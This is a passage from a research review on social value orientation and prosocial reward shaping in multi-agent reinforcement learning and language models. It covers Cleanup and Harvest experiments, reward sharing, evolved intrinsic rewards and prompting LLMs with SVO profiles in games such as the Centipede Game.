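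Populations with more widely spread targets did not do clearly better than those with similar targets, as they should have if variety were the main cause. A wider spread helped slightly in the orchard when the average target was high, but the researchers found no significant effect in Cleanup. Perhaps a target near 75 degrees works better than one of 90 because the agent still has an incentive to collect some apples for itself.

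### Workers and takers

McKee and colleagues describe what happened among the uniform altruists as a variant of the lazy-agent problem. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, used this name for a failure in teams that learn from a single joint reward, where one agent learns to do something useful and a second stops trying because its clumsy attempts would lower the team's reward. In their example, the weaker of two football players learns not to shoot. Part of the difficulty, Du and colleagues explain, is that a shared reward doesn't show which agent's action earned it.

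The altruists could split into workers and takers even if they were all equally skilled. Each one's target is for the others to have all the apples, but at least one agent has to eat them. If five altruists eat equally, each is 45 degrees off target. If one eats everything, the other four are exactly on target and the eater is 90 degrees off. Stopping wouldn't bring the eater closer to its target, because the others would still have nothing, and it would lose the point it earns for each apple. Most of the altruists therefore did the work, while a few ate the apples.

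Kelley and Thibaut had noticed a similar problem in games between two people. In some, if one player acts for the other's benefit, the second player does better by following their own given payoffs than by being equally selfless.

The split also appeared without target angles, when Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five on Cleanup with a plain bonus for the other agents' average gains. The groups collected 1,530 apples per episode, the most of any method in the study, but the poorest agent got nothing. The richest ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity aversion with estimated rewards, the method that shared both work and apples evenly, produced about 12% fewer apples.

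Mohamed and colleagues also report Nash welfare, an average that equals the ordinary one when everyone gets the same amount and falls towards zero when anyone gets nothing. Nash welfare was 270 for the equal groups but only 70 for the groups that produced the most, even though the ordinary average for those most productive groups was about 300.

In another of their games, Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, before any agent at the door can collect 10. Selfish learners never pulled the lever. Agents with the bonus reached the maximum total of 17 points (two agents gaining 10 each, minus the 3 points lost at the lever), but the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. The researchers then gave some agents a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes. This spread the losses among the agents but reduced the total to about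 a quarter of the maximum, because the agents had no way to know whose turn it was.

### Why a target of equality did so little

The uniform populations at 45 degrees earned 1.1 in Cleanup, only slightly better than the selfish agents' −9.9. McKee and colleagues don't explain this, but a likely reason is that their penalty doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so a 45-degree target gives agents no incentive to increase the group's total reward.

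Cleaning can increase the penalty. If the others eat while one agent cleans, the cleaner's angle rises to 90 degrees, 45 degrees away from its target. An altruist's target is 90 degrees, so it would receive no penalty for the same outcome. The researchers also chose the penalty's weight by testing it on altruists, so it may not have suited the other agents.

To see how well agents met their targets, McKee and colleagues observed one mixed population in each game, with an average target of 75 degrees, over 100 episodes. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and tended to leave for it while they could still see apples. In both games, agents with higher targets ended up with more generous splits of reward, but the splits were generally more selfish than the targets.

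One likely reason is that every apple still earned an agent a full point, which could outweigh the penalty. Another is that five agents can't all have less than the others. Even if one takes everything, the five angles average only 72 degrees (four at 90 and one at 0), so a group whose targets average 75 degrees must fall short. So the gap is not good evidence that training failed to produce the intended preference.

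### Learning to deal with strangers

Training in a population with different settings could also help agents, since an agent that has met only one kind of partner may cope badly with others. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They trained four agents with angles of −15, 0, 60 and 75 degrees, using the cosine formula instead of a target. The agents played two-player games with the payoffs of a Stag Hunt, Chicken or the prisoner's dilemma. Before each encounter, they gathered green resources, which counted towards cooperating, and red ones, which counted towards defecting.

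Agents with higher angles gathered a larger share of green. Four selfish agents trained in the same way behaved much alike. The researchers then froze these agents' policies and trained new, purely selfish learners to do as well as possible against them.

In the Stag Hunt, a learner trained with the varied partners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while one trained with selfish partners always defected. In Chicken, the first learner tended to do the opposite of what its partner did, which is the best reply in that game. But in the prisoner's dilemma, both learners always defected.

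The thresholds for the cosine formula explain this failure. With the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent's best move depends on its partner's move only between 14.0 and 33.7 degrees, and all four settings lie outside that range. None of the partners responded to cooperation in a way that made it worthwhile, so a selfish learner had no reason to cooperate. To learn reciprocity, it would have needed partners that stop cooperating after a defection.

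The final test used unfamiliar partners, some of which did respond in this way. Scores in each test run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best, and are then averaged over the tests.

| Game | Practised with varied partners | Practised with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

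Externality Mushrooms has five players, and the researchers added a fifth agent at 90 degrees. Some mushrooms benefit only the eater, some benefit everyone, and some benefit only the others. Another kind takes 0.1 points from the eater and destroys other mushrooms. Agents with low or negative settings sometimes ate this kind, while agents with high settings ate more of the kinds that helped others.

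Madhushani and colleagues conclude that training with partners who have varied social preferences improves adaptation in some games. The table gives weak support for this, since it shows only small advantages in two games, with three training runs per condition. In the other two games, learners trained with selfish partners did better. Varying partners' skill seems to have helped more than varying their preferences in the mushroom game, where a learner that also practised with earlier, less capable versions of the selfish agents scored 0.846.

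### Adding fairness to altruism

Wei and colleagues tried to prevent the split between workers and takers without giving agents different settings. Their formula combines concern for the other agent with a preference for equality:

effective return = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α measures selfishness, so a lower value means more altruism. With ρ at 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and lowering ρ makes unequal splits less attractive. The formula applies to each agent's rewards from the current moment on, so a cleaner gets credit for apples that grow later.

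In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues set α to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2. Suppose two agents have ten apples to divide. With the same α but ρ at 1, an agent would most prefer to give the other all ten, which is worth 7 to it, compared with 5 for an even split. With ρ at 0.2, giving all ten away is worth only 1.7, while the even split is still worth 5. The agent would now most prefer to keep about 2.6 apples and give away 7.4, which is worth 5.5.

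They trained pairs of agents in ten runs of the harder version of Cleanup, where cleaning is unreliable. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the runs, compared with two runs with inequity-averse agents. When both agents received the average of their two rewards, one agent did all the cleaning in every run.

Pairs with the combined preference collected about 310 apples per episode, compared with 180 for the averaged reward, 140 for inequity aversion and 120 for selfish agents. Their equality score was 0.77, compared with 0.06 for the averaged reward. Yet they cleaned about 300 times per episode, only slightly more than the 280 for the averaged reward, so the division of work apparently mattered more than the amount. In the normal version of the game, both agents cleaned regularly in only six of ten runs, perhaps because one cleaner could more easily keep up alone.

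Wei and colleagues then varied α and ρ separately. Lowering α, which made the agents more altruistic, increased cleaning and spread it more evenly. But when α was very small, both the work and the rewards became very unequal, as they had among McKee's altruists. Lowering ρ barely changed total cleaning but made the work and rewards more equal.

In Harvest, the combined preference produced about 720 apples per episode, compared with 580 for the averaged reward and 490 for selfish agents. Most of the gain seems to have come from altruism, since the rewards were already fairly equal under every method. This comparison used only one random seed, so it is much less reliable than the Cleanup result. The Cleanup experiment had only two agents, so it doesn't show whether the combination would prevent the split in a group of five or thirty. The researchers also note that their agents rarely punished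 free-riders.

### How people judge the agents

In 2022, McKee and colleagues had 501 people play Coins with trained agents. Each coin was worth 1 point, and taking one of the other player's colour also deducted 2 points from that player. The researchers set the agents to 0 or 45 degrees, using the cosine formula instead of the target angle used in 2020. A 45-degree agent lost more reward from the other player's 2-point loss than it gained from the coin, and learned to leave such coins alone. The researchers also made some agents clumsy by replacing half of their actions with random ones.

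In the first of three experiments, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds and rated their partner after each. On a five-point scale that appears to start at 0, they rated the 45-degree agents 2.52 for warmth and the 0-degree agents 0.75. They rated the 45-degree agents slightly lower for competence, at 2.10 compared with 2.42.

Warmth ratings were a better predictor of which agents people preferred than the points they had earned with each agent. Each extra point on the warmth rating roughly doubled the odds of preferring an agent. In the third experiment, 301 people played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. An extra point on the warmth rating again doubled the odds that they would choose to play with the agent.

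The comparison between warmth and points somewhat favours warmth, because the screen never showed a running score. Participants had to judge how they were doing from the coins they saw the agent take, so a low warmth rating may partly reflect feeling that they had lost a lot.

Some people felt guilty about taking advantage of the 45-degree agents. One admitted, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy." Others were angry at the 0-degree agents, and one wanted to download an agent's code and erase it. When two agents seemed equally warm, people in the first two experiments tended to prefer the one that seemed less competent, and in the third, competence made no significant difference to whether they stayed.

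In the first experiment, agents also seemed slightly warmer overall when the researchers added random actions after training (1.73 compared with 1.55). People liked the 0-degree agent better with random actions than without them, probably because the random actions made it take fewer of their coins. The warmth score was based partly on how "well-intentioned" people rated the agent, but both versions of the 0-degree agent had learned from the same selfish reward.

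## How should the setting be chosen?

Hughes and colleagues trained agents with many combinations of settings for envy and guilt, then kept the best combination. This kind of search takes a lot of computation, and its result may suit only one game. The designer also has to decide what "best" means, since the group that collects the most apples may include an agent that gets none. Other researchers have calculated the setting, evolved it, randomised it or taken it from people. Most settings require an agent to see others' rewards, and the most recent work tries to remove that requirement.

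### Calculating the weight

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how much players must care about the group before its best outcome can last. They add a multiple of the group's total payoff to each player's own:

effective payoff = own + α × total

The selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total payoff is also an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing their move alone.

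In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation has the highest total, 6. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) and lowers the total by 1 (from 6 to 5). Dividing the gain by the loss gives a selfishness level of 2. If a player adds twice the total to their own payoff, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 2 × 6 and defecting is worth 5 + 2 × 5, both of which equal 15.

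An α of 2 counts the player's own payoff three times and the other player's twice, because the total that α multiplies includes the player's own payoff. This is the same preference as a weight of 2/3 on the other's payoff, the weight at which cooperating with a cooperator becomes worthwhile. In general, the weight on each other player's payoff is α / (1 + α).

In a public goods game with n players and contributions multiplied by c, the level is (1 − c/n) / (c − 1). With four players and doubled contributions, this is 0.5, which corresponds to a weight of 1/3. With 100 players, it is 0.98, or a weight of just under 1/2. Players in a larger group have to care more about each of the others because less of each contribution comes back to the person who made it.

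The selfishness level can make a game look easier than it is. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's Stag Hunt, hunting together is an equilibrium and has the highest total payoff, so the selfishness level is 0. Yet a selfish agent should hunt only if it is more than 75% sure that its partner will hunt too.

The selfishness level can also make a game look harder than it is. Apt and Schäfer calculate an infinite level for the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource. Suppose two people share a pasture, and each unit of use earns 1 minus their combined use. Their total payoff is highest, at 0.25, when each uses 0.25. If one person increases their use to 0.251, they gain 0.000249, while the total falls by only 0.000001. The gain is 249 times the loss, and this ratio grows without limit as the increase gets smaller, so no finite α makes the exact optimum an equilibrium. But if each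 person put a weight of 0.9 on the other's payoff, they would each use about 0.256 and together get 99.9% of the best total.

### Sharing real rewards

A designer can give an agent any preference, but an independent owner may see no reason to accept one that costs them money. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) therefore considers a contract in which each player keeps a share s of what they earn and divides the rest equally among the others. The contract resolves the dilemma if cooperating becomes each player's best choice whatever the others do, which is a stricter test than Apt and Schäfer's.

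In the same prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators still get 3 each after the transfers. A player who defects on a cooperator keeps 5s, which is less than 3 if s is below 3/5. A player who cooperates with a defector receives 5 × (1 − s), which is more than the 1 from mutual defection if s is below 4/5. Both conditions hold if the players keep just under 60% of their earnings and pass on the rest. The limiting ratio of 40 to 60 is again 2/3, but here selfish players have a reason to agree to the contract, because it raises their payoffs from 1 each to 3 each.

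The two measures differ in the Stag Hunt. In Willis and colleagues' version, the selfishness level is again 0, but players must give each other a third of their rewards before hunting is the best choice whatever the other does.

Equal sharing can also give away more than necessary. Suppose three players sit in a ring, and each can give up 1 point to give the next player 3. If everyone shares equally with both others, they can keep at most 60% of their rewards. If each player shares only with the neighbour whose cooperation benefits them, they can keep 75%. With ten players in the ring, the figures are 25% and 75%. So a single weight on everyone else's payoff may be far higher than a game requires.

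The contract needs a currency that all players value equally and some way to enforce payment. Even then, a player may do better by refusing to sign. In Chicken, for example, someone who expects the other player to cooperate anyway has no reason to pay for it.

### Estimating the threshold by training

Nobody can calculate the threshold for a game like Cleanup by hand, because cooperation there consists of hundreds of small actions. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training agents, starting with one and adding others until the group was complete. This taught the agents the game and usually left them selfish. The researchers then gradually lowered the share of reward that each agent kept until the group's total stopped improving.

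In a seven-player version of Harvest, the total jumped from 295 to 540 when the share fell from 0.33 to 0.29. At a share of 0.29, an agent values an apple for another agent at about 0.4 of an apple for itself. In Cleanup, the best share was 0.25, which corresponds to a weight of 0.5. The Cleanup estimate is less certain. The total was somewhat lower at a share of 0.29 (p = 0.06), and Willis and colleagues rejected that share only because they used a cutoff of 0.1. With the more usual cutoff of 0.05, the estimate would have been 0.29. They trained only five groups for each game.

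The threshold also depends on the agents' prior training. Agents that had previously played only alone learned to cooperate, though more slowly, while keeping slightly more than the estimated share. The published figures therefore describe how much sharing it takes before a group that has learned to be selfish will cooperate. A designer who starts with untrained agents may need less sharing.

Sharing rewards did not help in Externality Mushrooms, the game that Madhushani and colleagues also used. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, and agents that eat the kind that benefits everyone end up better off themselves. Selfish agents trained from scratch failed to discover this because the benefit arrives too late. Selfish agents did much better when the researchers added players gradually. The agents trained from scratch failed because they lacked skill, which more concern for others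 would not have fixed.

### Evolving the reward

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used evolutionary selection to choose the formula itself. Each agent had a policy and a second, very small neural network, which turned the recent rewards of all five agents in a game into an intrinsic reward. The policy learned from the apples it collected plus this intrinsic reward. The training system updated the reward networks far more slowly, replacing those that scored badly with slightly altered copies of those that scored well. Selection could therefore depend on results over whole episodes, while the reward network gave the policy a signal at every step.

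At first, each agent had its own reward network, and selection favoured the agents that earned the most for themselves. In Cleanup, groups drawn at random did no better than groups without reward networks, which earned about zero. In Harvest, they did only moderately better.

Selecting agents by how many apples each one eats would fail because it favors free-riders. Suppose a random change makes one agent value its groupmates' rewards, so it cleans the river. All five agents now have more apples to eat, but the cleaner has less time to eat them, so its network loses to those of the free-riders.

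Wang and colleagues then gave all five agents in an episode the same reward network and scored it on the group's total return, while still scoring each policy on its own agent's return. A network that led agents to clean now scored higher because its score included everyone's extra apples, and no agent in the group had a selfish network that would lead it to take advantage of the others' cleaning. These groups did as well as agents with hand-tuned inequity aversion in both games.

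Individual networks also worked when the researchers grouped the most cooperative agents together, because cooperators then benefited from each other's work. But this requires a reliable measure of cooperativeness, such as the number of steps an agent spends cleaning, and outside a simulation an agent might have good reason to fake being cooperative.

Evolution produced different reward networks for the two games. In Cleanup, the network mostly rewarded an agent when others got apples. In Harvest, it combined two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues think helped stop agents from overharvesting. This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that guilt worked in Cleanup and envy in Harvest, and it makes a universal setting look unlikely.

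The designer still has to choose the score that selection uses. Wang and colleagues used the group's total reward, and equality tended to be lower in Cleanup than in Harvest even when the total was high. A designer who cares about the poorest agent would have to build that concern into the score.

### Training under random preferences

A fixed weight high enough to make an agent cooperate with cooperators may also make it cooperate with defectors. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) avoided this by changing the agents' preferences in every training episode. A program randomly grouped the agents and set how much reward each would share with the others in its group. The agents saw only noisy versions of these shares, with the amount of noise varying by agent. In the tests, each agent received only its own reward and saw this information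 without noise.

An agent that doesn't know whether its partner shares its interests can find out by watching what the partner does. Baker expected this uncertainty to teach agents to respond to each other's behaviour. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2, ordinary selfish learners ended up always defecting. Agents trained under random preferences cooperated with each other, and they defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

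In this game, agents learned to defect when both saw the same noisy information. When they saw different information but were equally uncertain, they learned to cooperate, often even with a partner that always defected. In Cleanup and Harvest, the noise made no important difference, and random sharing alone produced cooperation. Whether uncertainty about partners matters therefore depends on the game.

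Agents also learned to use reputations, though not reliably. In a three-agent version, an agent watched another agent play and then played with it for the first time. It usually defected against agents that had always defected and cooperated with those that had always cooperated. In a harder test, an agent first played with a cooperative partner, then watched that partner play a defector, and finally played both. It cooperated more with its old partner, by up to 60% in some runs, but far from perfectly.

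Baker also tested three agents in a simulated world with enough food for two. Agents trained under random preferences earned more and died less often on average than selfish ones. They did this by forming a pair and keeping the third agent away from the food, and in some cases one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths. The pairs were stronger when the agents had been uncertain about their shares in training than when they had known them exactly. The training had taught the agents to cooperate without determining which agents they should cooperate with.

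### Taking the setting from people

A self-driving car has to deal with human drivers, whose preferences no designer chose. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) had a car estimate other drivers' SVO from how they moved. The car used each estimate to predict what the driver would do, assuming that both driver and car act in their own best interests, given the weight each gives the other's interests. It then planned its own path within safety limits. In a test on 92 merges by human drivers, including SVO reduced the error in predicted movements by 25%. MIT News reports that in simulated left turns, the car waited when the approaching driver was more egoistic.

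Estimating SVO from observed motion doesn't require a questionnaire, and Pierson told TU Delft that it would be useful far beyond driving. But the estimate is just the angle that best explains the movement, and a driver who fails to make room might be selfish, late for work or unaware of the car. The reason may not matter much for predicting the next few seconds, but it would matter if someone used the angle to measure the driver's character or copied it into an agent. Knowing how selfish other drivers are also doesn't determine how much weight the car should give their interests.

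Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to copy a human setting into agents. They used data from 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery while in a brain scanner. Sometimes participants chose only for themselves, sometimes they chose for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Participants regularly rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a participant's happiness fell after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. They used this estimate, 1.118, as the weight on a penalty that an agent received when it chose the lottery and its partner got less than the lottery's average payout.

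| Weight on the guilt penalty | Share of safe choices | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0.101 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 |
| 1.118 (from people) | 0.459 | 18.4 |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 0.484 | not reported |

The weight behind the match with people is close to a guess. Its standard error is 7.39, more than six times the estimate, and the p-value is 0.44, so the data are compatible with no guilt. Although Mehta and Shah call the weight "neurally calibrated", they calculated it from the happiness ratings and the record of outcomes, without using the brain scans. The units also differ. The estimate is in happiness points per bad result, while the agents' penalty multiplies a shortfall in payoff, so there is no reason for the same number to be right for both.

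Mehta and Shah trained each kind of agent only once, so the gap between 0.398 and 0.459 could be partly chance. People might also choose the safe payment because they dislike risk. These agents had no such dislike, so the guilt penalty had to produce all their extra caution. Agents can therefore match the human rate without matching human guilt. A better test would compare how much people and agents change their choices when a partner is affected.

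The approach could still work with better data, and researchers have also used people's SVO profiles to write prompts for language models. But a designer has to justify matching people as a goal. The agents closest to people had the lowest total return in this experiment, and people have many tendencies that nobody would want to copy.

### Doing without others' rewards

Almost every method described so far for learning agents requires information about the rewards others receive. In a simulation, the designer can supply it. A robot working with people, or with another company's robots, can see what they do but not what rewards they receive.

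The self-referenced method of Mohamed and colleagues, from October 2026, fills this gap with the agent's own experience. Each agent applies its learned model of its own reward to the others:

estimated reward of another = own reward model (what the other saw, did and saw next)

In Escape Room, for example, an agent learns from its own exits that reaching the open door is worth 10 points. When it sees another agent reach the door, it estimates that the other agent also earned 10 points. This estimate can then replace the other agent's true reward in any of the usual formulas.

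Mohamed and colleagues tried two ways of using the estimates. One adds a social term to the agent's reward, as in the inequity-averse agents that shared the cleaning in Cleanup. The other changes how much credit each action gets during training, without changing the reward. An action gets extra credit if the others' situations then turn out better than the agent would have expected from its own experience.

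Adding to the reward worked better for inequity aversion, and changing the credit generally worked better for a simple preference that others do well. In Harvest, agents with the second combination earned about twice as much as selfish learners and ate their apples about four times as late in the episode. They kept cooperating when they could see only part of the map, a condition in which cooperation among the inequity-averse agents had collapsed. Agents with access to true rewards still collected more in Harvest, where the reward model was least accurate, partly because the large fines dominated what it learned.

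The method has less information to use when agents have had different experiences. An agent that only cleans may stop encountering apples and forget what they are worth, so the researchers kept reminding each agent of its past rewards. An agent that had never been fined would have no basis for recognising that a fine harms someone else.

It also assumes that others want what the agent wants. Mohamed and colleagues tested this by making apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Cleanup. The self-referenced agents still cooperated, and the poorest of them did better than the poorest agent in groups with access to true rewards. But the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and so got about twice the return. This also happened when agents had access to true rewards, so the test doesn't show that mistaken estimates caused the inequality. The test was mild,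 since every agent still liked apples. An agent that assumes others share its tastes could do real harm to someone who wants something entirely different.

### Information and goals

The methods differ in how much they need to know about others and in where their idea of a good result comes from.

| Method | Information needed | What counts as good |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness level | Every payoff in the game | The highest total, however the players divide it |
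| Reward transfer | Every payoff, and a way to enforce the contract | The highest total, if the players agree to the contract |
| Evolved reward | Everyone's rewards, over many episodes | Whatever score the designer uses for selection |
| Random preferences | Everyone's rewards in training, and their actions afterwards | Each agent's own reward, after training with sharing the designer chose |
| SVO from driving | Other drivers' movements | Whatever the car's designer decides |
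| Guilt from human data | People's ratings and choices, and the partner's payoff in training | Choosing as people do |
| Self-reference | What others see and do in training, but not their rewards | The agent's own reward, applied to others with a weight the designer chose |

Self-reference needs the least information about rewards, but the designer still has to choose its weight. Mohamed and colleagues tested many weights and then selected the best agents twice, once by total return and once by Nash welfare. In Cleanup, the agents that saw others' true rewards earned the highest total but left their poorest member with nothing. Self-referenced agents achieved the highest Nash welfare, collecting fewer apples but dividing them almost equally. A designer could not decide which of these groups to prefer by measuring the game further.

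## Can a prompt give a language model a social value orientation?

Conditioning, which means describing the social value orientation in a language model's prompt, takes far less compute than training a reinforcement learner on a new reward, and it doesn't require access to the other players' rewards. But a description like "generous" doesn't specify how many of its own points the model should give up to gain another player one point, so the designer has to watch the model play to learn what effect the description has.

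### Early role prompts

Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 various roles. The altruistic ones included "a selfless philanthropist" and the competitive ones "a ruthless equities trader". No role mentioned payoffs, so the same text could be used in different games. The model played a dictator game and six rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with partners that followed simple rules. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

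| Role | Giving as dictator | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Cooperative | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Neutral or none | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Selfish | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Competitive | 0.03 | 0.34 |

The roles came out in a sensible order in both games, even though the instructions also told the model to earn money.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, told eight models to pretend to be altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive, then gave them the slider measure of social value orientation (SVO). GPT-4 came closest to the assigned orientations, and nearly all the models did best when told to be prosocial.

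A model can also fail by mixing up its own payoff with the other person's, as a sample dialogue in the paper shows. On the slider item that always pays the chooser 85, a model in the altruistic role gave the other person 50 instead of the full 85. It explained that it was keeping 50 for itself and giving away 85, so its answer looked less generous than its explanation.

### From slider answers to another game

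Zhang and colleagues assigned an orientation and then tested it with a questionnaire about orientations. A harder test is whether the assigned orientation carries over to a different kind of game. Saponara and colleagues used the Centipede Game, in which a pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. On each turn, one player can either pass or stop the game and take three quarters of the pot.

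| Turn | Who chooses | A and B get, if that player stops | Weight needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30, 10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | B | 20, 60 | 0.43 |
| 3 | A | 90, 30 | 0.56 |
| 4 | B | 40, 120 | 0.64 |
| 5 | A | 150, 50 | 0.69 |
| 6 | B | 60, 180 | 0.50 (fair-end only) |

If B passes on turn 6, both players get nothing in the zero-end version and 140 each in the fair-end version. A selfish B would therefore stop on turn 6 in either version. A selfish A who foresees this would stop on turn 5, to get 150 instead of 60. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so A would stop on turn 1 and take 30.

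The last column shows the simple weight on the other's payoff that a player must exceed to pass, if they expect the other to stop on the next turn. For example, passing on turn 3 loses A 50 points and gains B 90, so A will pass only if A's weight exceeds 50/90, or about 0.56. A player who expects the other to pass can have a selfish reason to pass too.

The researchers had data from 164 people who played the zero-end version and 162 who played the fair-end version. They put the same choices to eight models from OpenAI, Alibaba, Meta and Google, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and recorded each model's probability of stopping on each turn.

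Without a profile, the models differed widely. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end version, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, was almost certain to stop from turn 3 on. Three of the smaller models stopped on most turns. Most models played the two versions similarly, whereas people played differently depending on the ending.

The researchers then added 56 SVO profiles from the human participants. Each prompt listed the six slider items, the options one person had chosen, and the resulting angle and category, then told the model to act accordingly. To represent the whole sample, they weighted each profile by how common it was.

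The distance from human play is the average gap between the models' and people's probabilities of stopping. The profiles reduced it from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end version, an average reduction of 25% per model, and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end version, an average reduction of 36% per model.

The models also responded to the profiles in the right direction. The next table compares the probability of stopping for a score of 8 degrees, common among individualists, with the probability for a score of 37 degrees, common among prosocials. Both probabilities come from the curves that Saponara and colleagues fitted to all eight models' choices.

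| Turn | Zero-end, 8° | Zero-end, 37° | Fair-end, 8° | Fair-end, 37° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

A higher SVO made stopping less likely on every turn except the last turn of the zero-end version, where passing would leave both players with nothing, so a player who cares about the other should stop. Stopping mostly became more likely as the game went on, as the weight needed to pass increased. It fell on turn 6 of the fair-end version, where a smaller weight is enough. The dip in stopping on turn 4 for individualist profiles doesn't fit this pattern. Some models seem to have been less inclined to stop simply because they were Player B.

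Even so, in the zero-end version, all but two of the models with profiles were further from human play than a player who tosses a coin on every turn. In the fair-end version, five of the eight were closer to it than the coin-tosser. Coin-tossing is a demanding baseline because it can never be more than 50 percentage points off, whereas a model that is certain to stop can be off by much more. The profiles moved the models towards human play, but often not far enough to overcome their default tendencies.

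GPT-5.4-Mini was one of the two models that beat the coin in the zero-end version, and it came closest to people in the fair-end version. Yet it almost always failed a comprehension question about what B gets if B passes on turn 2 and A then stops (the answer is 30). A player who passes risks this outcome, so the model probably didn't match people by weighing the payoffs as they would. It may have relied partly on the category in the prompt, since a model can connect the word "prosocial" with passing without using the numbers. Removing the word would show how much it matters.

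### The models' own scores

In the second half of the study, Saponara and colleagues tested whether the models had an SVO of their own that could explain how they played without a profile. They gave each model the slider measure in four forms. One prompt asked the model, as a participant, to choose the option it most preferred, and the other asked it, as an expert, to predict what a participant would prefer. They used each prompt with every item's nine options in the usual order and in reverse.

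The models' average scores were generally higher when they predicted someone else's choice. Most scores changed only a little, but with the options in the usual order, GPT-5.4's went from self-interested to prosocial. A selfish person might also expect others to be more generous, so this shift isn't necessarily a sign of instability.

The effect of option order is harder to justify, since reversing the list doesn't change the options. Reversing the order lowered the scores on average, with clear drops for Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4-Nano, but GPT-5.4's score rose.

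All the averages fell between 8 and 37 degrees, but this is weak evidence of humanlike preferences because marking the middle of every slider also gives a score in that range.

Saponara and colleagues also found no overall relation between a model's own SVO score and how long it kept the game going when it had no profile. With only eight models, the study could easily have missed a correlation as weak as the one between SVO and cooperation in people, which is about 0.3. Even so, the scores are not a reliable guide to how a particular model will play.

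Saponara and colleagues conclude that a model can simulate people with different social preferences without having stable ones of its own. A model would get a stable slider score only if its preference stayed the same when the wording or order changed. Simulating someone with a certain profile only requires information about which choices usually go with which preferences, and text written by people contains a great deal of it.

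The game prompts also support this conclusion. In half of them, the profile belonged to an unnamed participant, and the model had to predict that person's moves. The results were generally similar when the prompt presented the preferences as the model's own. The models could therefore use the same knowledge whether the preferences were supposedly theirs or someone else's.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) points to a similar weakness in questionnaires about values. Across five wordings of each task, scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% relative to their average, while decisions in described scenarios varied by only 2.5%. A model's decisions in concrete situations may therefore be steadier than its answers about itself. Saponara and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since each model's default play changed little between prompts.

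### Telling a model its own personality

If a questionnaire score describes something that already guides a model's choices, telling the model its score should barely change them. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a standard personality questionnaire 20 times each. All three scored about 4.3 out of 5 for agreeableness, which covers empathy and cooperativeness, compared with a human average of 3.66. The models then played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma (payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0), with or without their own scores in the prompt.

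Adding the scores increased cooperation in all three models. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with partners that always defected or moved at random, and earned less as a result. Before its scores were added to the prompt, GPT-5 often cooperated until the last round and then defected. With them, it almost always cooperated with partners that cooperated or reciprocated, but it still rarely cooperated with one that always defected. The scores evidently worked as an instruction, not just a description of existing behavior.

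Sakai and colleagues also set one trait at a time to 1 or 5. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even with a partner that always did. At 5, GPT-4o cooperated more with partners that defected, while GPT-5 remained more selective.

The researchers describe the prompt as biasing the models' choices, rather than giving them a personality like a person's. They also argue that the models did more than match "agreeable" to "cooperate", because they adjusted to their partners. This is convincing for GPT-5 at high agreeableness, but at the lowest setting two of the three models made the same move every time, which is what simple matching would produce.

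### A longer game with five players

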